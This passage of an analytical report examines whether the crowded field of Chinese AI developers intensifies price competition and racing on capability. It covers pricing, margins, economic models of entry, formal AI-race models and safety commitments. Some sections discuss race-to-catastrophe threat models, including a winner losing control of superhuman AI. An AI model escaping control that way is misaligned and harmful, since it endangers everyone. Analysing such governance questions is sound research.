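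## Has the crowd made competition fiercer?

Chinese developers have competed hard on price since 2024, but the number of contenders explains only part of this. One newcomer started the price war, and falling costs made many of the cuts possible. In 2026 the average price doubled, although the field was as crowded as before. Developers also compete to release capable models quickly, which matters more for safety than price competition does. The few American leaders release new models about as often as their Chinese rivals.

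### The price war of 2024

DeepSeek set off the price war on 6 May 2024 with its V2 model. It charged 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens of input, the text a customer sends, and 2 yuan per million tokens of output, the text the model writes. Baidu was then charging 120 yuan for one of its best models. The main rivals responded over the next two weeks, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*:

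| Date | Developer | Change (per million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Zhipu | GLM-3-Turbo from 5 yuan to 1 yuan |
| 15 May | ByteDance | Doubao priced at 0.8 yuan |
| 21 May | Alibaba | Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan |
| 21 May, four hours later | Baidu | Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite free |

ByteDance said its price was 99 per cent below the industry average for business customers, Fortune (2024) reported. Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek followed on 22 May, each making a basic model free.

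Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said he had not meant to start a price war. In a July 2024 interview, available in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he explained that DeepSeek had worked out its costs and added a small profit. He said Zhipu had cut the price of only an entry-level model, and the others followed once ByteDance cut the price of a flagship model to match DeepSeek's. He believed the big companies were selling at a loss because their costs were much higher. Liang had reason to overstate his company's efficiency, but V2 did have a new design that used only 5 to 13 per cent as much memory as the usual one.

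The big companies could afford such losses because cheap models attract customers to their cloud services. Fu Sheng, head of the app developer Cheetah Mobile, pointed out in Zheng's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* (2024) that start-ups had no such business to fall back on. Kai-Fu Lee kept 01.AI's best model at 20 yuan and said that price wars hurt everyone who takes part. The Chinese term for such competition is involution (内卷), which exhausts the rivals and leaves none better off. Instead of joining in, Moonshot tried asking users for tips.

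01.AI and Moonshot both stayed out of the price war. 01.AI later stopped competing, while Moonshot went on to lead the Chinese field, so staying out did not decide a start-up's fate. Liang predicted that two or three of the six other well-known start-ups would survive, and two years later three (Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot) were still contenders.

### Cuts and rises since 2025

In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu announced that its Ernie chatbot would be free from April. *Baidu to Turn AI Model Ernie Bot Free-of-Charge From April 1* (Tang, 2025) attributed the decision to intense competition and falling development costs. *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product* (Lim, 2025) described it as an attempt to catch up.

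Developers' pricing then diverged in 2026. Zhipu raised the price of its programming subscription by at least 30 per cent in February, when it launched GLM-5, and charged customers abroad 67 to 100 per cent more for direct access to its models. 凤凰网 reported that Zhipu later raised prices several more times.

In late May, Xiaomi cut the price of its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99 per cent. More cuts followed in June, Jiang (2026) reported in *AI for less*. MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 models, Alibaba offered half off Qwen3.7-Max for a shopping festival, and Tencent took nearly 70 per cent off one of its models. By August, leading developers were reportedly turning from price cuts to higher prices and paid licences (Chen, 2026, *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization*). Another round of cuts came with new models in September.

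In May DeepSeek announced a 75 per cent price cut for V4-Pro, but this only made permanent a temporary discount that customers were already getting. On 17 August it raised its prices by 50 to 1,100 per cent, depending on the item, and began charging twice as much at peak hours as at other times. V4-Pro's output had cost $0.87 per million tokens with the discount, so the full price must have been about $3.48. The new peak price was $3.96, only 14 per cent above the old full price, and the off-peak price was well below it.

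Until August 2026, DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, cost 1 yuan for input and 2 yuan for output, the same as V2 two years earlier, though V4-Flash was much better. From 17 August, its peak prices were 3 yuan for input and 9 yuan for output, according to 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026).

By then prices varied very widely. The figures below come from 张, in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, and Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*.

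| Model | Price per million output tokens, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak | $1.98 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, peak | $3.96 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.2 | $4.40 |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5 | $10 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | $15 (about 100 yuan) |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | $25 |

Moonshot was charging more than Anthropic charged for one of its models, and almost four times DeepSeek's peak-hour price. Prices would not have varied this much if all the contenders had been in a price war.

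### Why the average price doubled

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tracks developers' prices, converting them to a common scale. Its average rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in data collected from January to August 2026. The average for typical foreign models released in 2026 was 117.8 yuan, nearly nine times as high.

An average like this can double without anyone paying more for the same thing. Developers keep replacing their models with larger ones, and by August nearly half of the models in the survey could take in a million tokens at once. The survey covers access through cloud platforms, so it leaves out free chatbots. It also doesn't track the price of a fixed level of ability, which may well have kept falling.

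Chinese customers used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December. When price and quantity both rise, demand has usually grown faster than supply. An executive at a chip company told Yicai that tokens were in short supply across the industry. Prices therefore most likely doubled because developers did not have enough chips to serve everyone who wanted their models.

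This makes the doubling poor evidence that rivalry has weakened. But the doubling also counts against the idea that the number of contenders determines the price. Prices rose even though none of the eight contenders dropped out in 2026 and Xiaomi had only recently joined them.

### What the margins show

Whether low prices come from rivalry or from low costs depends on how much developers keep from each sale. The usual measure is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service:

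gross margin = (revenue − direct cost) / revenue

DeepSeek's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, had a gross margin of 82.9 per cent in the first seven months of 2026, according to unnamed people who spoke to The Information. At that margin, customers paid nearly six times what it cost to serve them, even before the August price rise. DeepSeek could charge very little and still make money on each sale because its costs were even lower.

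A second account fits the leaked figure. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Liang told investors in May 2026 that the API business should earn back the cost of its equipment within ten months. If the equipment lasts five years, it earns six times its cost, so cost is one-sixth of revenue and the margin is 83.3 per cent. However, an industry insider told Global Times for *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) that DeepSeek's prices were close to the cost of electricity alone, which is hard to reconcile with either figure.

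DeepSeek as a whole still lost 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million yuan. Its overall gross margin was only 44.6 per cent, probably because the free chatbot uses chips and brings in little revenue. It also spent about 11 billion yuan on chips, servers and other infrastructure, 23 times its revenue. Investors pay for most of DeepSeek's expansion, so token prices have little effect on how much it can spend on research this year.

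MiniMax's gross margin was much thinner, at 17.9 per cent in the first half of 2026, up from 12.1 per cent a year earlier, 卜 reported. But its adjusted loss of $293 million had more to do with research than with the price war that such a thin margin suggests. If its margin had been 82.9 per cent on the same sales, its gross profit would have been about $97 million instead of $21 million. It would still have lost about $217 million, because research and development cost three times that higher gross profit.

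Both companies have since grown fast. MiniMax's annualised revenue reached $800 million in August, according to 财新网's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). DeepSeek's annualised revenue more than doubled in a few months to $1 billion, helped by the price rise, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. Price increases that large should have driven away many customers if they had seen other models as perfect substitutes.

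In *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, Li (2026) reported estimates by the bank UBS for the industry as a whole. Chinese developers charge 10 to 20 per cent of foreign prices, yet have API margins of 20 to 40 per cent. They run smaller models, use a smaller part of each model for any one task, and keep their chips busy more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with an industry norm of 40 to 50 per cent.

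These estimates can be used to divide the price gap roughly between costs and rivalry. Suppose an American developer charges 100 and has a margin of 60 per cent, so its cost is 40. At the middle of UBS's ranges, a Chinese developer charges 15 with a margin of 30 per cent, so its cost is 10.5. To earn the American margin, it would have to charge about 26. Lower costs therefore account for the drop from 100 to 26, and thinner margins for the drop from 26 to 15. Rivalry might explain the thinner margins, but lower costs account for much more of the gap, partly because some Chinese models are smaller.

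Costs have been falling everywhere. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. The cheapest model at that level came from Google, so the fall did not depend on Chinese competition. In China, a technician told Global Times that V4 needed 27 per cent as much computing power as its predecessor. A developer with that saving could cut its price by 73 per cent and keep the same margin.

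Rivalry shows more clearly in the timing of the cuts. Alibaba cut prices by up to 97 per cent on 21 May 2024, and Baidu made models free four hours later. Both companies were responding to competitors, as their costs had not fallen that far in a day. Falling costs made low prices possible, but rivalry made developers cut prices sooner, and sometimes by more than their costs had fallen.

### Similar and different models

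In what economists call Bertrand competition, two sellers of identical products are enough to push the price close to cost. Suppose two developers have identical models that cost 1 yuan per million tokens to run, and both charge 5 yuan. If one cuts its price to 4.90 yuan, it wins all the customers and gives up only 2 per cent of the price on each sale. The other then has reason to charge 4.80 yuan, and the cuts stop only when the price is close to 1 yuan.

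In May 2024 Zhang Junlin, a research head at the social media company Sina Weibo, told Yicai that Chinese models had become so alike that if one internet company cut its prices, the others had to follow or fall behind.

Some customers switch for a lower price. After Xiaomi's cut, MiMo-V2.5 handled 1.7 trillion tokens in a week on OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many developers' models. That was roughly eleven times the previous week's total, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China’s AI Rivals to Slash Prices*. The increase was not necessarily good business, because a developer that cuts every price by 99 per cent needs a hundred times the usage to earn the same revenue.

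Differences between models stop the undercutting before prices fall to cost. Suppose customers with difficult programming work think Moonshot's model is worth 3 yuan more per million tokens than a rival's. Even if the rival sells at its cost of 1 yuan, Moonshot can charge them almost 4 yuan. According to 凤凰网, analysts at the brokerage China Securities say customers care mostly about performance when the price is above about $3 per million output tokens, and below that they compare prices, provided the model is good enough.

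Developers can also differentiate the products within their own range. In September 2026 Zhipu released a version of GLM-5.3-Flash that was five times as fast as the original and charged 2.5 times as much for it, Securities Times reported.

But a high price doesn't prove a high margin. Zhou cites a test of Kimi K3 on a server with eight Nvidia chips. Processing a million input tokens and a million output tokens would cost about $17.70 at the rental rates of Runpod, a cloud company. Moonshot's own costs are probably lower, but K3 is a very large model, and part of its $15 output price must cover the cost of running it.

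The chip shortage also limits undercutting, because a developer gains nothing by attracting customers it cannot serve. DeepSeek's half-price off-peak hours fit this explanation, since it has idle chips at night and cuts prices to attract work for them, which it has no need to do during the day.

### Would a twelfth contender matter?

The best-known study of how competition changes with the number of firms suggests that the crowd of developers would have little effect. Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, looked at doctors, dentists, pharmacists, plumbers and tyre dealers in 202 isolated American towns. They had little information on profits, so they estimated how many residents a town needed to support one firm, two firms and so on.

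| Doctors in town | Residents needed | Residents per doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 880 | 880 |
| 2 | 3,490 | 1,745 |
| 3 | 5,780 | 1,927 |
| 4 | 7,720 | 1,930 |
| 5 | 9,140 | 1,828 |

Two doctors would have needed only 1,760 residents if the second had not reduced what each could earn per resident. They needed almost twice that, which suggests that competition cut their margins sharply. The third doctor had a small further effect, and the fourth and fifth had almost none. Across the five trades, Bresnahan and Reiss found that nearly all the change in competitive behaviour came with the second or third firm.

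Steven Salop's *Monopolistic Competition with Outside Goods* (1979) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a pattern. In his model, *n* firms sell evenly spaced varieties of a product, and each charges

p = c + t/n,

where *c* is the cost of one unit and *t* measures how strongly customers prefer the variety closest to their needs. Going from two firms to three reduces the price by t/6. Going from 11 to 12 reduces it by t/132, or 22 times less.

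On this evidence, China would have had strong price competition with only three or four contenders, and losing a few of the present eight would not weaken it much. In the Chinese press, 字母榜's *智谱 VS Deepseek，两条分叉的自进化树* (2026) likewise calls the race towards artificial general intelligence essentially a contest between three companies, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot. When Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August, it published results in eight areas, and the model beat DeepSeek's V4 Pro in seven.

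But a new AI developer may bring a technology that changes everyone's costs, whereas a new small-town doctor usually offers the same service at about the same cost. China already had far more than three developers in April 2024, and Baidu was still charging 120 yuan. Prices collapsed when one developer arrived with a cheaper design, the kind of firm competition economists call a maverick.

A crowd makes a maverick more likely. Suppose each contender has an independent one-in-ten chance of being one. The chance of at least one is then 27 per cent with three contenders, 57 per cent with eight and 72 per cent with twelve. This gives the talent-scarcity argument some support. Liang said nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad, and a country with fewer good researchers would have been less likely to produce DeepSeek. But the twelfth contender adds only about three percentage points to the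 chance of a maverick.

### Price competition in the United States

Large price cuts are not a sign of a crowded national field, because American developers have made them too. Dario Amodei counted only three to five American developers near the frontier in early 2025. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80 per cent in June 2025. In August 2026 it announced cuts of 80 per cent for one of its GPT-5.6 models and 20 per cent for another, and Anthropic dropped a plan to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5.

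Liu attributes the August decisions to competition from China. Eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter that month were Chinese, so American developers had reason to worry about losing customers. But Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 categories of work, and OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing with each other. The timing alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

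If Liu is right, the United States is a poor example of what happens with only a few developers, because its companies also compete with Chinese ones. Chinese companies compete abroad too. MiniMax earned 61 per cent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026. But the two markets overlap only partially, since Anthropic doesn't offer its services in China.

American margins are also lower than a small field might suggest. OpenAI's gross margin was 39 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, below DeepSeek's overall 44.6 per cent. Anthropic expected its own to rise from 40 per cent in 2025 to 63 per cent in 2026. 张 compares these figures with DeepSeek's 82.9 per cent, but that number covers only the API, so the overall margin is the fairer comparison.

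### Competition on speed and capability

For safety, price matters less than how quickly developers release more capable models. A developer can cut its price without shortening its tests, but testing is one of the few things it can cut at the last minute to release a model before a rival does. Price still has some effect, because a cheap model reaches more people, including those who would misuse it.

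The list below gives some of the main releases of 2026, with the month by which each model was out.

| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-5 (February), GLM-5.2 (June), GLM-5.3 (August), GLM-5.4 (December) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 (April), K2.7 Code (June), K3 (August), K3.1 Pro (October) |
| DeepSeek | V4 (April), V4.1-Flash (September) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 (August), GPT-6 Astra (October), GPT-6.2 Astra (December) |
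| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (June), Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 (August), Fable 5.2 (December) |

Zhipu and Moonshot released something new every two or three months, and so did OpenAI and Anthropic, which had fewer domestic rivals. The comparison is rough because each company decides what counts as a new version, but it gives no sign that a crowded field has sped up releases.

Many releases involve less work than one would expect from a new version number. GLM-5.3 uses the same 743-billion-parameter pre-trained base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training. DeepSeek improved V4 Pro in the same way between its preview and final versions. A developer without enough chips for a new pre-training run can therefore still release new versions steadily.

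Investors sometimes reward new models. Zhipu's shares rose 11.5 per cent on the day it launched GLM-5.1 and 32.8 per cent with GLM-5.2, but fell 3.6 per cent with GLM-5.3 despite strong test results. A listed company that depends on investors to cover its losses has reason to release the next model soon, however many competitors it has.

The clearest report of shortened testing comes from the United States. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, down from months. People familiar with the work blamed pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said its tests had become more efficient, partly through automation. OpenAI had only a few close rivals at the time, so a small field did not prevent the haste that proponents of the talent-scarcity argument associate with a large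 one.

The evidence on China is indirect. Zhipu made GLM-5.2 generally available in mid-June and launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, about 60 days later. It probably couldn't have released them so close together if each version had needed the regulator's usual review of two to five months. The dates don't show how long Zhipu spent on testing, or whether it would have tested for longer with fewer rivals.

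A new version of a model can behave very differently from the last one even when both have the same base. GLM-5.3 scored 28.3 on a test of command-line work where GLM-5.2 had scored 4.6, and it had the highest score in the world on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws. Both attackers and defenders can use that skill, so a developer that treats such an update as minor and tests it lightly could miss a serious risk.

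## What does theory say about adding contenders?

In most formal models of an AI race, adding developers makes everyone less careful, as the talent-scarcity argument assumes. But the size of the effect depends on how close the leaders are and what they know about each other, and under some assumptions a larger field is safer. Agreements are harder to keep among many developers, although how quickly cheating is detected can matter more than the number of parties.

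### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's own level of safety.

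A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. With *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and with *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much skill matters, and when it is large, cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the shortcut only makes its AI more dangerous, at a cost of ε/*n*. The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

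*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Extra teams lower *s* because each team then has less to lose by taking a shortcut but no less to gain. Only the winner's precautions matter, so a team with a one-in-twelve chance of winning has only a one-in-twelve chance that its precautions will matter.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

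| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 3 | 0% | 3% | 17% |
| 8 | 0% | 21% | 38% |
| 12 | 33% | 43% | 49% |

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a field of eight is as safe as a field of two, but a field of twelve is much more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, adding a third team lowers the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against two others than against one. As more teams join, even fairly strong ones start to take chances.

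Extra teams also add little risk when the race is already very dangerous. If µ is only 0.5 and no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, the risk is 50 per cent with two teams, 88 per cent with eight and 92 per cent with twelve.

China is closest to the case in which every team knows every team's capability, since public tests rank the developers every few weeks. In that case the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e* (up to 1), where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it leads by 0.1 and *e* is 0.5, its safety is 0.2 whether it has one rival or eleven. The leader of two evenly matched developers can therefore choose less safety than the leader of twelve whose capabilities are far apart. A larger field is more dangerous only because it is more likely to contain a close second. The average lead is µ/(*n* + 1), which for µ = 4 is 1.0 with three teams and 0.31 with twelve.

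### When extra developers share the same chips

Real developers have to divide a limited number of chips between speed and safety, which this model leaves out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) starts from that choice. In its model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, because each would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway and may as well try to win.

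This fits China's chip shortage quite well, but the model doesn't imply that more chips would always make things worse. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, when only a few firms compete, they may put some of their extra resources into safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on a similar race. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to use for making models more capable. It accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated danger by at least

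*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start helps, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The threshold rises with *N* because each laboratory counts a smaller part of the danger it causes and has more rivals to take the prize from.

| Laboratories | Compute used for capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
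|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 81% |

The risks themselves mean little, because Gan took the 75 per cent risk for three laboratories from another group's scenario. The pattern is more informative. Four laboratories already do as much research as the model allows, so adding a fifth or a twelfth would change nothing. In small-town markets, too, most of the change in competition came with the first few firms.

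Gan also assumes that the industry's total danger at a given level of research stays the same no matter how many laboratories share it. If each newcomer instead adds a danger of its own, laboratories may do less research as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, which covered up to five laboratories.

Open publication could slow the race. If every laboratory published every finding immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Chinese developers publish a great deal, but only after a delay, and they keep part of their methods private, so they should get only some of this benefit.

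### When a larger field is safer

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion about numbers. In this model the most reckless developer determines the risk for everyone, whether or not it wins. The probability of a catastrophe is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *N*²(1 + π/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)απ)).

π is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how strongly the contest favours the most powerful technology. With π = 0.1 and α = 3, the risk is 6.7 per cent with two developers, 3.1 per cent with eight and 2.2 per cent with twelve. A developer suffers the same loss in a catastrophe however many others there are, but a small increase in power is less likely to win the contest in a larger field.

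These figures describe the best outcome the developers can sustain. An outcome in which they are all as reckless as possible is also always stable, because a single cautious developer would fall behind without making anyone safer. The result about the number of developers also holds only if the gain from winning is no larger than the loss from a catastrophe. If the gain is ten times the loss, the formula gives the highest risk with four developers.

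Polborn later co-wrote the 2026 model in which fragmentation raises the risk, so the disagreement comes from the assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues' version suits a world in which the first developer to build superhuman AI might lose control of it, because then only the winner's care matters. If any capable AI model could cause the disaster, for example by helping criminals, every developer's care matters, as in Polborn's earlier version. But most of the harm from such misuse would fall on outsiders, so a company might well want to win more than it feared the damage. The reassuring result therefore holds only if any contender could cause the disaster and the disaster would also ruin the company responsible.

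Developers' release decisions also depend on how similar their technologies are. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms deciding when to release a product that might be unsafe. The firms are more likely to release too early when their technologies carry similar risks. If one is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waits will probably face a successful rival with a head start. But when the firms' own tests are poor, each may wait for the other to find out whether the technology is safe. Chinese developers often borrow one another's designs, so both premature release and waiting for a rival are more likely among them than among developers with very different models.

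Experiments on group size are inconclusive. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models played races with two to five players. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed from model to model. Some of the models could recite the rules but lost track of the game, so their choices are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

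### Keeping an agreement

Developers that recognise the danger of racing could agree to slow down. Economists have studied a similar problem in price agreements. Suppose *n* firms sell the same product, keep the price high, and split a profit of *M* equally in each period, so each earns *M*/*n*. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns *M*, but the others then cut their prices too, and no firm makes a profit afterwards.

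Let δ be the weight a firm places on profit one period later, compared with the same profit now. Keeping the agreement is worth

*M*/*n* + δ*M*/*n* + δ²*M*/*n* + … = *M* / (*n*(1 − δ)).

Breaking it is worth *M*. A firm therefore keeps its word only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The required weight is 0.67 for three firms, 0.88 for eight and 0.92 for twelve. In a larger group, each firm has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by taking everyone else's. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, lists the number of competitors first among the factors that affect such agreements.

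A period lasts as long as a cheating firm has before its rivals respond, and its length can matter more than *n*. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, δ is 0.99 if rivals respond within a month, which is high enough for an agreement among up to 126 firms. If they take a year, δ is 0.91 and the limit is 11 firms. If they take three years, δ is 0.75 and the limit is four.

Firms that may not survive put less weight on the future. *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015) shows that agreements are also harder to sustain when the market might end at any time. For a start-up with a 30 per cent chance of closing within a year, the weight on the future would fall from 0.91 to 0.64 (0.91 × 0.7), too low for an agreement even among three firms. This could matter for Chinese start-ups that depend on investors to cover heavy losses.

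Even firms that want to comply may fail. If each of three firms complies with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that all three comply is 0.9³, or 0.73. For twelve firms it is 0.9¹², or 0.28. Each of the twelve would have to comply with probability of about 0.97 for the group to match the three.

Assuming independence may understate the chance that all twelve firms comply, because firms that face the same inspector, or that comply only while the others do, will tend to keep or break their promises together. Full compliance also may not be necessary. On average, 10.8 of the twelve firms comply, which is a good result if each firm adds separately to the danger but a poor one if a single reckless firm can cause the disaster.

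### How safety agreements differ from price agreements

A firm that undercuts a price agreement always gains, at least briefly, but a developer that breaks a safety agreement exposes itself to the same disaster as everyone else, so it may prefer to hold back if its rivals do. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse two firms in this position. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues once the danger outweighs the profit from continuing, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. The same reasoning works for any number of firms, so having many developers is not in itself an obstacle to stopping.

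Safety work is harder for rivals to observe than prices because it takes place inside a company. When firms learn only after a long delay that a rival has decided to stop, they may race until disaster strikes. They always do so if they have too little trust that the rival is rational. Such trust is harder in a larger group, which is more likely to include a developer that never takes precautions, as *To regulate or not* (2019) points out. If each developer has a 5 per cent chance of never taking precautions, the chance that at least one never does rises from 14 per cent among three developers to 46 per cent among twelve.

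Cheating on a safety agreement is also harder to punish than cheating on a price-fixing agreement. When one firm undercuts the agreed price, the others can retaliate by cutting their own prices, which benefits customers. AI developers would have to retaliate by racing, which endangers everyone. They may not get the chance, because a developer that gains a decisive lead by cheating has nothing to fear from later retaliation.

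*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk the firms might either race or hold back, and at high risk only restraint is stable. Merging many developers into two would therefore not prevent a race if both considered the danger small. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their new capabilities until they release a product.

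The effect of a rule also depends on whether it limits speed. Gan finds that if a rule raised every laboratory's share of compute for safety from 5 to 25 per cent but did not limit speed, the laboratories would increase their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. Risk would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent, compared with 6 per cent under a rule that set the best common pace. Gan applies this finding to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for controls and audits but does not limit speed.

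### Followers and governments

Most Chinese developers trail the Americans by several months, so they may have little effect on how fast the frontier moves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the risk depends only on the most advanced firm. The leader can pause, but the follower keeps racing until it catches up, which limits how long the leader can wait without losing its lead. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, an American leader that paused would have about seven months before they caught up, and less if they were speeding up.

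Developers who are behind may also take less care themselves. In the human experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, not on the level of risk. Chinese developers might therefore hurry because they are behind the Americans, even if China had only two developers.

When a government can bind its developers, fewer parties have to agree. If the American and Chinese governments each keep their word with probability 0.9, both do so with probability 0.81, compared with 0.28 for twelve companies acting separately. Some models already treat each country as one player. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does so for the United States and China, but acknowledges that companies and smaller states may also be players.

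*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries choosing between racing and a moratorium. How much a country gains by racing depends on technological uncertainty, σ. If the countries are level and one pauses, racing raises the other's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent when σ is 0.1, but only to 54 per cent when σ is 1. Two governments might therefore accept a pause if they think the outcome depends mostly on luck.

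A government still has to make its companies comply. Suppose there are twelve developers, each 90 per cent reliable, and the government catches and corrects nine out of ten lapses. Each developer then complies with 99 per cent probability, and the chance that all twelve comply is 89 per cent. With only three developers and no enforcement, the chance that all comply is 73 per cent, so a capable regulator could make an agreement more likely to hold than removing nine of the twelve companies would.

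The government must also want restraint. A government that sees AI as a contest with a foreign power may use its authority to make companies go faster. China's provincial governments also back rival companies, so keeping a promise made in Beijing may depend on provincial officials who want their local company to win.

### Predictions for China

The models give different predictions about Chinese developers:

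| Source | What to expect in China | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The leading developer takes more care when it is well ahead and less when a rival is close | A leader that is no more careful with a large lead than with a small one |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | With a fixed supply of chips, newcomers push developers to use more of their compute for speed | A steady or rising share for safety as the field grows |
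| Gan | Losing two or three of about eight contenders makes little difference to racing | A clear slowdown after a few contenders leave |
| Polborn | Developers take more care in a field of eight than they would in a field of two | Less care as the number of contenders rises |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | Developers race while they are behind the Americans, however many of them there are | Followers that slow down voluntarily |
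| *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* | Voluntary limits among eight to twelve developers fail unless cheating comes to light quickly | Voluntary limits that last without anyone checking |

The argument that a state can act in place of its firms also implies that developers will follow rules that the central government enforces, even in a crowded field. Such compliance would not contradict the prediction about voluntary limits, which can be tested fairly only on safety measures that the government has left to the developers.

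## Have Chinese developers coordinated on safety?

Chinese developers have coordinated on safety mainly where the government requires it. Anyone who offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must pass the same official checks, and 22 companies have also signed a set of voluntary commitments. But the checks deal mostly with content, and the commitments contain no limit that would cost a signatory much business.

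### The promises of 2024

Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to decide which risks from their models would be intolerable, to plan what they would do if a model came close to posing one, and to publish these plans before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, although the organisers had approached others. MiniMax and 01.AI signed later, and the list had grown to 20 developers by September 2025. Only two of China's eight contenders, Zhipu and MiniMax, are on it, since 01.AI has stopped trying to build leading models.

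*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept these promises. Zhipu still had not published a safety framework in mid-2026, two years after the Seoul summit. Compliance was uneven in other countries too, so the failure isn't unique to China or to crowded fields.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance is an industry body that works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Signatories promise to set up a safety team, test models before release, protect data, secure their infrastructure, disclose what their models can and cannot do, and research the safety of advanced systems.

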